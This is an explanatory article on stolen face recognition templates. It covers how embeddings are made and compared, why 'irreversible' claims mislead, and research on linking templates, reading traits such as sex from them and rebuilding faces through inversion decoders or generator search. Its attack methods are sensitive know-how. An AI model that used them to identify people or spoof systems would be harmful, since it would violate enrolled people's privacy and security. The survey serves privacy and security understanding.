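# Stolen face recognition templates: what the stored vectors reveal and how far they can be protected

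## What does a face recognition system store, and what would "irreversible" mean?

Face recognition software checks whether two images show the same person, or finds one person in a collection of known faces. Phones, banks, employers, police forces and border agencies use it. The software reduces each face to a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares these lists rather than comparing the photographs pixel by pixel. The embedding stored for an enrolled person is that person's template.

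Many operators keep the numerical template of a face and delete the photograph. They consider this a privacy safeguard because a thief who copies the database gets numbers instead of pictures. Vendors and public agencies often add that nobody can turn the numbers back into a face. However, researchers have published template inversion methods, which use a stored template to compute a new face image that the software accepts as the enrolled person. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because people use "irreversible" for several different properties. Distinguishing these properties requires some knowledge of how a system computes and compares templates.

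### From photograph to template

Suppose Anna enrols in the face recognition system at her office door. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes how such a system processes her photograph. A detector finds the face, turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. A phone photo may be 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, so shrinking it removes most of the fine detail, including individual hairs and skin pores. A neural network then takes the red, green and blue values of the square and passes them through many layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions. The last layer outputs the embedding, a vector that typically has around 512 numbers, according to Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers*. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* describes much the same sequence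 for Amazon's commercial service, and AWS says elsewhere that its face collections hold these vectors and no images.

When a neural network produces the template, usually no single number stands for the eyes or the mouth. Idency's *Why biometric templates are not photos* lists the distance between the eyes and the width of the mouth among the features that a system may pick out, but that description better fits the system Woodrow Bledsoe built in the 1960s, which worked from 20 such distances.

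Training determines what the numbers represent. Developers show the network labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people and adjust it until photographs of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. This pushes the network to discard much of what is in a photograph, including lighting, expression, head position and camera noise, but to keep whatever distinguishes the person.

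### Comparing two templates

Most published networks scale each embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, the software commonly takes the cosine of the angle between them:

S(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (length of a × length of b)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some systems use straight-line distance instead. For vectors of length one, distance ranks pairs in the same order of similarity as the score S, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2S.

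This example uses three numbers instead of 512. Suppose the network turns Anna's enrolment photograph into the vector (2.4, 3.0, 3.2). Its length is √(5.76 + 9.00 + 10.24) = 5, and dividing each number by 5 gives the template (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). The next morning, Anna's face at the door produces (0.36, 0.48, 0.80). The similarity is 0.48 × 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.48 + 0.64 × 0.80, or about 0.97. The door opens if this exceeds the matching threshold, which the operator chooses.

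| Face at the door | Embedding | Similarity to Anna's template | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, good light | (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) | 0.97 | accept | accept |
| Anna, poor light | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.74 | accept | reject |
| Ben | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.77 | accept | reject |
| Carla | (0.80, −0.60, 0.00) | 0.02 | reject | reject |

No threshold sorts these four correctly, because Ben scores higher than Anna does in poor light. Operators therefore describe a threshold by two rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. Here it is one in two at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.8. The true match rate (TMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts, which falls from two in two at 0.5 to one in two at 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but turns away more of the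 right people.

Real systems run at far lower false match rates. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early study of attacks on neural-network templates, used a threshold of 0.51 for a false match rate of 0.1% and 0.38 for a rate of 1% on a standard set of photographs. A rebuilt face that scores 0.45 would therefore be accepted at the 1% setting but rejected at the 0.1% setting. An attack success rate, the share of rebuilt faces that a system accepts as the enrolled person, means little unless the false match rate is reported with it. A raw score also means little by itself, because developers use their own scales. Microsoft warns customers of its Face service that a confidence score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces match.

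The system at Anna's office door performs verification if she first claims to be Anna, for example by presenting a card, and it compares her face with Anna's template alone. It performs identification if she just walks up and it searches all its templates for her. The US Department of Homeland Security rule *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025) describes identification at the border. The border agency uses passport, visa and earlier border photographs to assemble a gallery of templates for the travellers it expects on a flight or ship. It then compares the template from a live photograph with that gallery. Each additional template searched adds another chance of error. At an FMR of 0.1%, a search through 10,000 strangers would wrongly match about ten people, so large galleries need stricter thresholds or a person to check the candidates.

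### The case for irreversibility

Microsoft states in its current documentation for Face that "the original images cannot be reconstructed based on a facial template", and it published almost the same sentence in March 2019. The TSA, the US agency responsible for airport security, assures passengers that its templates "cannot be reverse-engineered to recreate the original image". GovCIO Media's article *CBP's Facial ID Tech in Focus at House Hearing* quoted a US Customs and Border Protection official who listed "irreversible biometric templates" among four safeguards for passengers' data.

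A sound counting argument supports these statements. A 112 by 112 colour image has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, while the template has 512. With the usual 8 bits per colour value, the image takes 301,056 bits. If the system stores each number of the template in 32 bits, the template takes 16,384. So there are 2^301,056 possible images and at most 2^16,384 possible templates, which means that on average at least 2^284,672 images share each template. The template doesn't record which of these images Anna enrolled with, so no method can work that out from the template, however much computing power it uses.

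The full photograph is even harder to recover. A picture of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels has 36 million colour values, and the system discarded nearly all of them before the network processed the image. Cropping removed whatever was behind Anna. If its training succeeded, the network then suppressed her expression and the lighting.

A defender can also argue that a thief can do very little with a template's 512 numbers without knowing which network produced them. The numbers can't be interpreted without that network, and networks differ. The UK's College of Policing tells forces that templates are proprietary to each recognition algorithm, and that changing the algorithm means generating new templates from the original images.

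The defenders are therefore right that a thief cannot recover the exact enrolment photograph from the template. The one exception is trivial, because the thief must already have that photograph among a set of candidates. He can then run each candidate through the network and see which one reproduces the template exactly.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

A thief may not care about the exact photograph. Write *t* for the stolen template, F for the network and τ for the matching threshold. "Irreversible" could then mean any of these:

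- Nobody can recover the exact photograph from *t*.
- Nobody can find any image *x* that the system accepts, that is, any *x* with S(F(*x*), *t*) ≥ τ.
- Nobody can learn from *t* what the person looks like, or facts about them such as sex or age.

The counting argument establishes only that the exact photograph can't be recovered. Someone who learns that two secret numbers add up to 10 can't work out which two they were, but if a lock opens for any pair that adds up to 10, that person can open it with 3 and 7. When many inputs share one output, the original is harder to identify, but a working substitute is easier to find. A face recognition system is less strict than this lock because it accepts any embedding within a certain angle of the template. At Mai and colleagues' threshold of 0.51, that angle is about 59 degrees.

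An FMR of 0.1% means that about one stranger in a thousand passes as Anna, so accepted images are not rare. Someone who holds her template and can run the network could compare it with photographs of a thousand other people and expect about one to clear the threshold, without using an inversion method. (The rate is an average over many pairs of people, so Anna may be easier or harder to match.) With a stricter threshold that lowers the FMR to one in a million, the same search needs about a million photographs, which is tedious but possible.

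Idency's *How facial recognition works and why we dont store your face* compares the template to a password hash, the scrambled value that a website stores in place of a password, but the comparison fails on security. A good hash is secure because finding any input that produces the stored value takes an impossible amount of work, and because changing one letter of the password changes the hash completely, so a near miss gives no hint. Many inputs also share each hash value, but the security doesn't depend on that. An embedding has to keep similar inputs close together. Two photographs of Anna must give nearby lists of numbers or the system could not recognise her, and an attacker can use the same closeness to tell whether a trial image is getting nearer to a match. The National Academies conclude that templates lack the privacy benefits of one-way hashes and are "generally reversible", though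 "with some difficulty, to something with some resemblance to the original face".

It is harder to settle by argument whether a thief can learn what Anna looks like. Nearly all of the 2^301,056 possible images look like static, and real faces vary in far fewer ways. According to the National Academies, an older technique called eigenfaces described a face image of 4,096 pixels with about 100 numbers and could rebuild the image from them with adequate fidelity. So a large reduction in the number of values does not by itself hide a face. Eigenfaces are weaker evidence about modern templates, though, because their mathematics made rebuilding straightforward, and a recognition network is not designed for that. Modern templates certainly keep information about identity. The best algorithms of 2023 returned the right person 99.9% of the time when searching police photographs of 12 million people,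 taken under good conditions. Information that singles out one face in 12 million could well reveal something about what the face looks like, but only experiments can show how much.

The official statements differ in which of these meanings they use. Microsoft and the TSA refer only to the original image, and what they say about it is correct. A passenger could easily conclude that a stolen template is harmless, but that does not follow. TimeTec's *About face enrollment* makes this unjustified inference when it says that the template is "non-reversible to the original image, thus, it cannot be used elsewhere". Idency goes beyond the original photograph and says that no one can recreate a customer's face from the stored data. Suprema, a maker of door terminals, certifies that it is not possible to reproduce the original image and prove the identity through a face recognition expert. It also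 relies on 256-bit AES, a standard encryption method, to keep thieves from the template, and Idency says its templates are encrypted too. Encryption may protect a template very well against theft, but once someone has decrypted the template, its numbers are as revealing as if they had never been encrypted.

Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Face* describes face recognition templates as "sensitive" and advises customers to restrict who can access them.

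### How researchers test a rebuilt face

Any experiment on template inversion starts from an assumption about what the attacker has. *DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a recent inversion method, describes the two standard assumptions. With white-box access, the attacker has the template and knows the network's internal parameters, and can therefore calculate how each small change to an image would change its embedding. With black-box access, the attacker has the template but can only feed images to the network and see the results. The attacker does not have a photograph of the person in either case.

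Black-box access at least partly overcomes the protection that defenders attribute to proprietary networks. Mai and colleagues reason that an attacker could buy the vendor's software kit, which contains the network in usable form. White-box access is a stronger assumption, but it is realistic when a product uses a network that its developers have released to the public. The assumption fails if the thief cannot find out which network made the templates or cannot get a copy.

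Mai and colleagues also define two tests of success, and the meaning of any success rate depends on which one was used. The first, a type-I attack, compares the rebuilt face with the enrolled photograph that the template came from. It shows whether the thief could get past the system whose database leaked, since that system compares newcomers with the same template. The second, a type-II attack, compares the rebuilt face with a different photograph of the same person. This is harder, because the rebuilt face may reproduce quirks of the enrolled photograph, such as a trace of its lighting or pose, that the network failed to suppress. Success on this test suggests that the rebuilt face captures something of the person, and that it might work where Anna enrolled with another picture.

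In both tests the researchers may use the network that made the template, so an image can score higher because of artefacts that affect that network, without looking more like Anna. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the similarity on the target network eventually made their images do worse on other networks. They therefore judge a rebuilt face by whether networks not used in the attack also recognise it, against other photographs as well as the original. Acceptance by a different system is called transfer.

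An attack's success also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and how the rebuilt image enters the system. Mai and colleagues allowed only a few tries per person, but let the attacker feed the image straight into the network, bypassing the camera. This is called an injection attack. In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a print or screen up to the camera, so the image must still match after the camera captures it and must pass any check for a live face. High laboratory scores usually come from injection attacks.

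### What ISO/IEC 24745 requires

The international standard on the subject is stricter than any of the vendors' statements. ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), lists irreversibility and unlinkability as privacy requirements and renewability as a security requirement.

The standard defines irreversibility as a property of the transform that turns a person's biometric data into the stored record. Knowledge of that record "cannot be used to determine any information about the generative biometric data", meaning the data that went into the transform. These data can be either the photograph or the features extracted from it. An embedding can therefore be what a protection method has to hide, and turning a face into an embedding does not by itself meet the requirement. Because the definition covers "any information", a record that revealed only Anna's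 sex would fail.

Encrypting the template is not enough either. The standard uses the term "pseudonymous identifier" for the protected record that stands in for a person, and it excludes data encrypted with any cipher that the system can undo before the comparison. Mai and colleagues explain why ordinary ciphers are excluded. Two photographs of one person never give identical numbers, and ordinary encryption turns similar templates into dissimilar data, so the system has to decrypt the template before it can compare.

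Unlinkability means that nobody can connect two stored records with each other or with the person they came from. Plain embeddings from the same network are linkable by design. If Anna's gym and her office run the same software, a thief with both databases can match her two templates using the same comparison the door system uses. If they run different networks, the embeddings can't be compared directly, and Wang and colleagues argue that system-specific embeddings improve unlinkability for this reason.

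Renewability is the ability to derive several unlinkable records from the same person, each good enough to recognise them and none revealing the original. It is needed because people can't replace a stolen face as they would a password. Without it, enrolling again after a theft does little to protect Anna. If her new photograph is the one taken the morning after she first enrolled, her new template has a similarity of 0.97 to the stolen one, and an image that opened the door before will probably open it again.

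## What does a template reveal before any face is rebuilt?

A thief can find out whose template he has stolen without rebuilding the face. In a method called linkage, he runs the same network on photographs of known people and compares the results with the template, as the system at the office door does. If a photograph of Anna scores above the threshold, the template is probably hers. The template also reveals soft biometrics, which are traits such as sex, age or ethnicity that describe a person but don't uniquely identify them.

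### Putting a name to a template

Suppose the thief has labelled photographs of a million people, one of them Anna, and sets the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. He compares her template with 999,999 strangers, so he should expect about one false match. Whether Anna's photograph also clears the threshold depends on the true match rate. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, measured this rate for ten freely available networks on a difficult set of photographs and video frames, often combining several pictures of a person. At one in a million, the best network accepted 91% of the true pairs and the worst 41%. With a good network, the thief will therefore tend to have two names, and a city or an employer elsewhere in the stolen record may decide between them. If he loosens the threshold to one in 10,000, the best networks find 97%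 of the true pairs, but he must also sort through about 100 strangers.

A thief can match people across two databases built with the same network without having any photographs or the network itself. If Anna's gym has 2,000 members and her office has 500 staff, there are a million pairs to compare, so the thief should again expect about one false match. If 50 people belong to both, the best network would find about 45 of them. If the office records include names and the gym records contain only health data, the thief can then link those 45 people's names to their health data.

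To identify someone, the thief needs the unencrypted template, a photograph or another template of the same person, and a way to make the two comparable. Black-box access to the network is enough to make them comparable. Without a labelled picture of a person, the thief can't identify them, but could still recognise the same unknown person in several databases.

### When a different network prevents linkage

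Wang and colleagues' argument that system-specific embeddings improve unlinkability has good experimental support. In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) trained separate copies of one network design on the same photographs. The copies recognised people equally well, but their templates were so incompatible that two images of one person from different copies typically scored as less similar than images of two different people from the same copy. They propose that operators could cancel stolen templates by switching to a new copy and enrolling everyone again.

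This incompatibility may be easy to reverse, though. Cosine similarity depends only on the angles between vectors, and training does not fix the orientation of the whole set. Suppose a second network turns Anna's enrolment photograph into (0.60, −0.64, −0.48), where the first produced (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). These are the same three numbers in another order, with two signs reversed. If the second network treats every face this way, her photograph from the next morning becomes (0.48, −0.80, −0.36), and her two templates from that network still match at 0.97. Comparing her enrolment templates across the two networks gives −0.40, but anyone who works out the rule can undo it.

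With real networks, a thief can estimate the rule from faces that both have processed. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the embeddings of face *i* in the first and second networks, he looks for the matrix W that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between *aᵢ*W and *bᵢ*, which a standard formula gives directly. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, tried this on well-known face recognition networks and tested it on people whose faces were not used in the fitting. Without the matrix, templates of the same person from two different networks matched about as rarely as templates of strangers. The matrix raised the true match rate at an FMR of 1% to between 64% and 97% on average, depending on the set of photographs. A matrix fitted on one set also worked on another. Rubab and colleagues conclude that templates from separately trained networks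 are "transferable rather than revocable".

McNeely-White and colleagues did not test Bhatta and colleagues' retrained copies, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But two of the ten networks they did test had nearly identical training, and these were highly compatible after mapping.

To link templates from two different networks, a thief needs pairs of templates, one from each network, that he knows belong to the same person. If he can run both networks, he can make as many pairs as he likes from any photographs. Otherwise he needs some people whose templates he can already match, and McNeely-White and colleagues put the number required in the hundreds. They once linked templates without access to either network. Two participants in a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, had given them embeddings tagged with random identifiers for the source images. The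 team used the identifiers to pair the embeddings and could then link faces it had never seen. Using different networks therefore blocks linkage as long as the thief can obtain neither the networks nor a known overlap between the databases.

Strict thresholds also help the defender. At an FMR of 1%, the comparison of gym and office would produce about 10,000 false matches, which is useless for linking everyone, though it may do for checking whether a template belongs to one of ten suspects. McNeely-White and colleagues found little loss from mapping at 1%, but at much lower rates some of their mappings failed. Nobody in these studies has shown reliable linkage between arbitrary networks at one in a million. (The same kind of mapping can feed a template into a face generator built for another network, a use that belongs with the generators below.)

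### Reading traits from the numbers

Developers train face recognition networks to tell people apart, not to record anyone's sex or hair colour. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tested how much of this information the templates contain anyway. They ran FaceNet and ArcFace, two networks widely used at the time, on celebrity photographs from CelebA, labelled with 40 attributes, and news photographs from LFW, labelled with 73. They trained a classifier on the templates of 70% of the people, then used it to predict the attributes of the other 30% from their templates alone. They measured its balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50% for a yes-or-no trait, however rare the trait is.

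An attribute counted as easily predictable if the score exceeded 90% over all test images, and as predictable if it exceeded 90% only over the half of the predictions about which the classifier was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable and another 35 were predictable. On CelebA, the classifier got sex right 98.9% of the time from FaceNet templates and 98.4% from ArcFace templates. Glasses, hats, beards and grey hair also scored above 90%, or came close, with either network. These traits were easier to predict than the shape of the nose or mouth, even though training should have taught the networks to ignore them, since people shave and take off their glasses.

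The headline numbers should be read with care, because traits that both collections label, such as sex, count twice among the 113. Some traits are also correlated. Nearly everyone with lipstick in CelebA is a woman, so a classifier that can predict sex can mostly predict lipstick too. And an attribute could count as easily predictable even if the classifier could predict it well from only one network's templates. On LFW, the classifier recognised the label "Black" with 95.3% accuracy from FaceNet templates but only 63.2% from ArcFace templates. Terhörst and colleagues suspected a shortage of training data, because they had discarded about half of the LFW labels as unreliable. They also warn that a failed prediction doesn't prove the trait is absent from the template, since a better classifier might find it.

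Later work supports that suspicion. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) fitted a single matrix that maps face recognition embeddings to those of models such as CLIP, which place images and text descriptions in the same space. They could then search a collection of templates by typing "an old person" or "a smiling young woman with blond hair". For nine queries about sex, age and ethnicity, templates from a version of ArcFace scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means that all the matching faces rank ahead of the others. The text model's own embeddings of the photographs scored 0.80, and templates put through a random matrix scored 0.28. Fitting the matrix takes seconds and needs no attribute labels, so an attacker no longer has to train a classifier for each trait.

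Rubab and colleagues used the same matrix to identify well-known people from their templates without any labelled photographs, by comparing the templates with names typed as text. This works because the text models were trained on captioned pictures of celebrities, so it is a much greater threat to a film star than to Anna.

*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the distance between two people's embeddings depends on whether they share an attribute. In five networks it did for a large majority of CelebA's 40 attributes, and men and women formed clearly separate regions. Training only pushes different people's embeddings apart, without any instruction to place men near men, so this grouping must come from the photographs and the way the network learns from them.

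Developers have tried to remove such traits from finished templates, usually claiming that their methods hide sensitive attributes while keeping recognition accurate (*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, 2021). That paper's attack recovered a person's sex by matching the protected templates against a small labelled database protected in the same way, according to the summary by Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues in *TEMPER* (2026).

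Öztürk and colleagues explain why no method can fully remove fixed traits such as sex from a template that identifies a person perfectly. A person's labelled sex is the same on every template of that person, so anyone who can tell exactly whose template it is also knows the sex. Removal can protect only people for whom the attacker has no labelled template, and it lowers recognition accuracy. With their own method, TEMPER, the best of four kinds of attacker reached at most 52.5% accuracy on sex, close to guessing. TEMPER kept a true match rate of 82.4% at a low false match rate, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

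### Attribute subspheres

Kim, Paik and colleagues proposed a more exact description of how traits are arranged in the embedding space in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025). Embeddings of length one are points on the surface of a sphere in, say, 512 dimensions. Keeping only *k* of those dimensions leaves a smaller sphere, or subsphere, inside the large one, much as the equator is a circle on the globe. Kim and colleagues conjecture that for a trait such as being male, there is a subsphere on which nearly every point corresponds to a male face.

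They took about 110,000 photographs labelled by sex and race and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each group's embeddings vary most. Then they mixed these directions in various proportions and had a face generator draw the results. Faces from the "male" directions stayed male, and the same held for the other groups. The conjecture doesn't require every man's embedding to lie on the male subsphere, although the paper's abstract can be read that way. The evidence also depends on a face generator, which might itself favour typical faces, though a second generator gave similar results.

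The subspheres lie close to almost everyone's template. The squared coordinates of a random vector of length one in *d* dimensions add up to 1, so any *k* of them add up to *k*/*d* on average. The cosine between the vector and the nearest point on a *k*-dimensional subsphere is the square root of that sum. With *k* = 128 and *d* = 512, the cosine is about √0.25 = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Kim and colleagues put the usual matching threshold at no more than 70 degrees, a cosine of 0.34. So for almost any man there is a point on the female subsphere that the system would accept as him.

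They used this to make faces of a chosen sex or race that Amazon's face comparison service accepted as someone else. On one set of celebrity photographs, the service accepted 92% to 99% of these faces at its default threshold, depending on the chosen trait, and 9% to 41% at the much stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. These attacks started from a photograph of the target, not from a stolen template. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) altered ArcFace embeddings directly. For 81% of women and 74% of men, they could make a classifier assign the altered embedding to the other sex while it still matched the original at an FMR of 0.1%.

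Given the 98% accuracy on sex, a thief can read Anna's sex from her template with some confidence. However, an image that the system accepts as Anna may show a man. Embeddings of real faces fall on the correct side of the boundary between the sexes, but the region that the system accepts around each one is wide enough to cross it.

### Encoders trained for other purposes

George and colleagues work at Persona, an identity verification company, and mainly studied general image encoders rather than face recognition networks. These encoders also turn pictures into vectors, and companies often use them to look for forged documents or recycled profile pictures. CLIP was trained on images with captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and SSCD was trained to detect copies of an image. If such vectors don't identify faces, a company can search pictures without running face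 recognition. Persona would benefit from that finding, so the details of the test matter.

The team used two sets of celebrity photographs, CelebA-20 and VGGFace2-20, with 20 pictures of each person. It trained a linear transformation on data from 320 people to bring out any identity information in the vectors. It chose the threshold on 80 other people, aiming for an FMR of one in 10,000, and tested on 80 more.

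It also tried to remove the identity information. For each of the 320 people, it averaged the 20 vectors, which evens out pose and background and leaves mainly what distinguishes that person. It then found the 192 directions along which these averages differed most (256 for DINOv2) and deleted them from every vector. For example, if vectors had three numbers and people's averages differed only in the first, deletion and rescaling would turn both (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0) into (0, 1, 0).

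| Network | CelebA-20, original | CelebA-20, after removal | VGGFace2-20, original | VGGFace2-20, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | not tried | 79.6% | not tried |
| AdaFace | 94.2% | not tried | 66.1% | not tried |

The table gives true match rates with 16 training photographs per person. ArcFace and AdaFace, the two face recognition networks, have much higher rates than the rest. After the removal, the general encoders kept nearly all of their accuracy at sorting everyday images, except SSCD, which kept about 85%. SSCD is built to find copies, and it kept 95% of its accuracy at that task.

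The smaller figures are rough. CelebA-20 supplied only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, so a single false match exceeds the target rate. A second set of runs with fewer repetitions put CLIP at 7.3% before removal and 3.5% after it, compared with 19.8% and 13.0% in the table. George and colleagues describe the rates after removal as typically close to chance, which understates them. A system that guessed at random and accepted one stranger in 10,000 would accept the right person just as rarely, and a rate of 4% is hundreds of times higher.

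The team then tried to rebuild faces from the vectors with four published inversion methods, Wang and colleagues' DiffMI, Bob, Vec2Face and ALSUV. Face recognition networks accepted between 67% and 100% of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace vectors, depending on the method. For faces rebuilt from the general encoders' vectors, the acceptance rate was almost zero with DiffMI and at most 9% with the other three. Removing the identity directions made little difference. The acceptance threshold was very lenient, a cosine of about 0.11 (84 degrees), so some of the few successes with the general encoders may be chance resemblances, and the ArcFace results don't show how often such faces would pass a strict system.

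George and colleagues say that failed inversions do not prove privacy, because a better image generator or more computing time might succeed. Their removal method does not guarantee protection against attackers who use non-linear methods, and it may work less well for groups poorly represented among the 320 people. They have not tested attackers with black-box access.

CLIP, SSCD and ArcFace all reduce a picture to 512 numbers in this test, so the counting argument for irreversibility applies equally to all three. Yet ArcFace vectors identify people reliably and the other two do so poorly, mainly because only ArcFace was trained to tell people apart. The general encoders still capture a little identity information. When Rubab and colleagues mapped such encoders onto each other, they matched between 22% and 32% of true pairs on average at an FMR of 1%, but fewer than 15% at 0.1% for most encoder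 combinations. CLIP's figures may be higher partly because the test sets contain celebrities, whose captioned pictures could have been in its training data.

The operator of a door system can't borrow Persona's remedy. The directions that it deletes are the ones by which the door recognises Anna.

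## How can a face image be computed from a template?

A thief who can run the network that made Anna's template can check how closely any picture matches it. Template inversion uses this check to make a picture of a face. Some methods start from an image and adjust it step by step until its embedding is close enough to the template. Others train a second neural network, called a decoder, that turns a template into a face image in a single pass.

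### The inversion objective

Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016), in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, stated the problem in a form that later work has mostly kept. If *t* is the stolen template and F is the network, the task is to find the image *x* that minimizes

L(x) = d(F(x), t) + R(x)

Here d is the distance between the image's embedding and the template. R is a penalty that should be zero for a realistic face and infinite for anything else. Without it, the search could return noise or a jumble of facial fragments, because most images that share a given embedding look like that. The network used was FaceNet, which produced embeddings of 128 numbers.

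The lock that opens for any two numbers adding up to 10 can illustrate the effect of the penalty. The two numbers represent the pixels of a two-pixel image, their sum represents its embedding, and 10 represents the stolen template. The usual search method, gradient descent, calculates how the error changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a little in the direction that reduces it. Here both pixels move by the same amount, so a search that starts from (2, 4) ends at (4, 6), and one that starts from (9, 3) ends at (8, 2). Both answers fit the template, and they differ only because the searches started from different points. If R penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, the search ends at (5, 5) wherever it starts. From all the images that fit the template, the penalty selects one whose neighbouring pixels are similar, as they usually are in photographs.

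Zhmoginov and Sandler used a penalty of this kind, called total variation, and found it essential for getting a realistic face. They also chose a "guiding image", a face in the pose they wanted, and penalized outputs that differed from it in the inner layers of the network. The result broke up into many partial faces if the guide had too little weight, and was almost indistinguishable from the guide if it had too much. A guide of the wrong sex could produce a face that looked like the guide with a few of the target's features, so they suggested first predicting the person's sex from the template. Terhörst and colleagues later showed that this prediction is easy.

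They observed that increasing the smoothness penalty moved the image's embedding further from the template but made the person easier to recognize. This matters for every later method, because it shows that the image whose embedding is closest to the template is not necessarily the best likeness.

This search needs white-box access, because it calculates gradients through the network. It also took hundreds or thousands of steps for each face.

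### Training a decoder

To avoid this, Zhmoginov and Sandler also trained a decoder. It spreads the 128 numbers over a coarse grid of 8 by 8 cells and repeatedly doubles the grid's resolution until it reaches picture size. In each training step, they gave the decoder an embedding, ran the resulting picture through FaceNet and adjusted the decoder to reduce L. The training did not require the picture to match the photograph that the embedding came from. On 100 templates, the best version's pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the template, while different real photographs of one person average about 0.6 on FaceNet. The rebuilt faces could score higher than real photographs because the decoder was trained to do well on FaceNet, which also did the scoring. Zhmoginov and Sandler did not test the pictures on a second network or report how many would pass a threshold.

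Cole, Belanger and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features*, dealt differently with the many images that fit a template. A recognition network suppresses pose, lighting and expression, so they trained the decoder to always produce a front-facing, evenly lit face with a neutral expression, rather than reconstruct those of the original photograph. From 2.6 million photographs, they obtained usable portraits of only about 1,000 people, so they blended these with one another to make a million training faces. The decoder separately predicts the positions of facial landmarks and a flat map of the skin and features, then warps the map to fit the landmarks.

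Cole and colleagues also rewarded the decoder when FaceNet gave the rebuilt face and the original similar embeddings. About 2% of the rebuilt faces fell outside FaceNet's published cut-off for the same person without this reward, and none did with it. They wanted to make avatars and correct the colours of photographs, and they worked from 1,024 numbers in an inner layer of FaceNet. A stolen database would hold only the final 128 numbers, so their result doesn't measure what a thief could do.

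Mai and colleagues reconstructed face images from templates with a decoder called NbNet, which needs only black-box access to the network that produces the templates. They ran face images through FaceNet and trained the decoder to turn each resulting template back into its image. Existing photograph collections contained too few people or too few pictures, so they first trained a face generator on them and used the generated faces to train the decoder. They compared two measures of error. The pixel loss adds up the differences in colour between the original and the rebuilt image. The perceptual loss compares how an inner layer of a general image recognition network represents the two images, which makes it less sensitive to small shifts in position or colour.

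The table gives the attack success rates on LFW at an FMR of 0.1%. NbNet-A and NbNet-B are two versions of the decoder that differ in how their layers are connected.

| Image presented to the system | Compared with the enrolled photo | Compared with another photo |
|---|---|---|
| NbNet-A, perceptual loss | 95.20% | 53.91% |
| NbNet-B, perceptual loss | 94.37% | 58.05% |
| NbNet-B, pixel loss | 89.52% | 37.09% |
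| NbNet-B, pixel loss, trained without generated faces | 72.53% | 27.38% |
| Earlier method without deep networks | 19.76% | 4.41% |
| Real photograph of the person | 100% | 97.33% |

The paper reports that a thief who attacks the system that leaked the template gets in 95.20% of the time. Against another photograph of the same person, he succeeds 58.05% of the time, compared with 97% for a real photograph. At the looser FMR of 1%, his success rate against another photograph rises to 87%. The 95.20% and 58.05% figures come from different versions of the decoder, but either version would support much the same conclusion.

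The choice of training pictures mattered a lot. On FRGC, a collection of frontal photographs, a decoder trained on frontal studio portraits passed the easier test 74% of the time, compared with 33% for the best decoder trained on pictures from the web. A thief who knows how an organization takes its enrolment photographs could probably use that knowledge to choose better training pictures.

Mai and colleagues' losses don't directly measure whether the recognition network would match the rebuilt face to the same person, since computing such a measure during training requires gradients that a black-box attacker doesn't have. *Vec2Face*, by Duong, Truong and colleagues (2020), trains a "student" network to reproduce the black-box network's outputs on many faces, then uses the student's gradients instead. On LFW, this raised a matcher's accuracy on the rebuilt faces from 77.57% to 97.06%. Adding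 a loss that keeps the faces rebuilt from one person's templates close together raised it to 99.13%. These figures aren't comparable with Mai and colleagues' rates because they measure the share of correct decisions over matching and non-matching pairs together, at no fixed false match rate, and guessing would score 50%.

### Searching among generated faces

By 2021, a good face generator could replace the penalty R. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 random numbers into a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture of a person who does not exist. Since its outputs look like faces, an attacker can vary the 512 numbers instead of the pixels. He looks for the *z* that minimizes d(F(G(z)), t), where *z* is the list of numbers and G is the generator.

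Vendrow and Vendrow (2021), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Deep Embeddings*, searched in this way with simulated annealing. This method tries random changes and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes accepts one that makes the match worse, though less often as the search goes on. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works with black-box access. It is slow, and they evaluated it on only 20 images.

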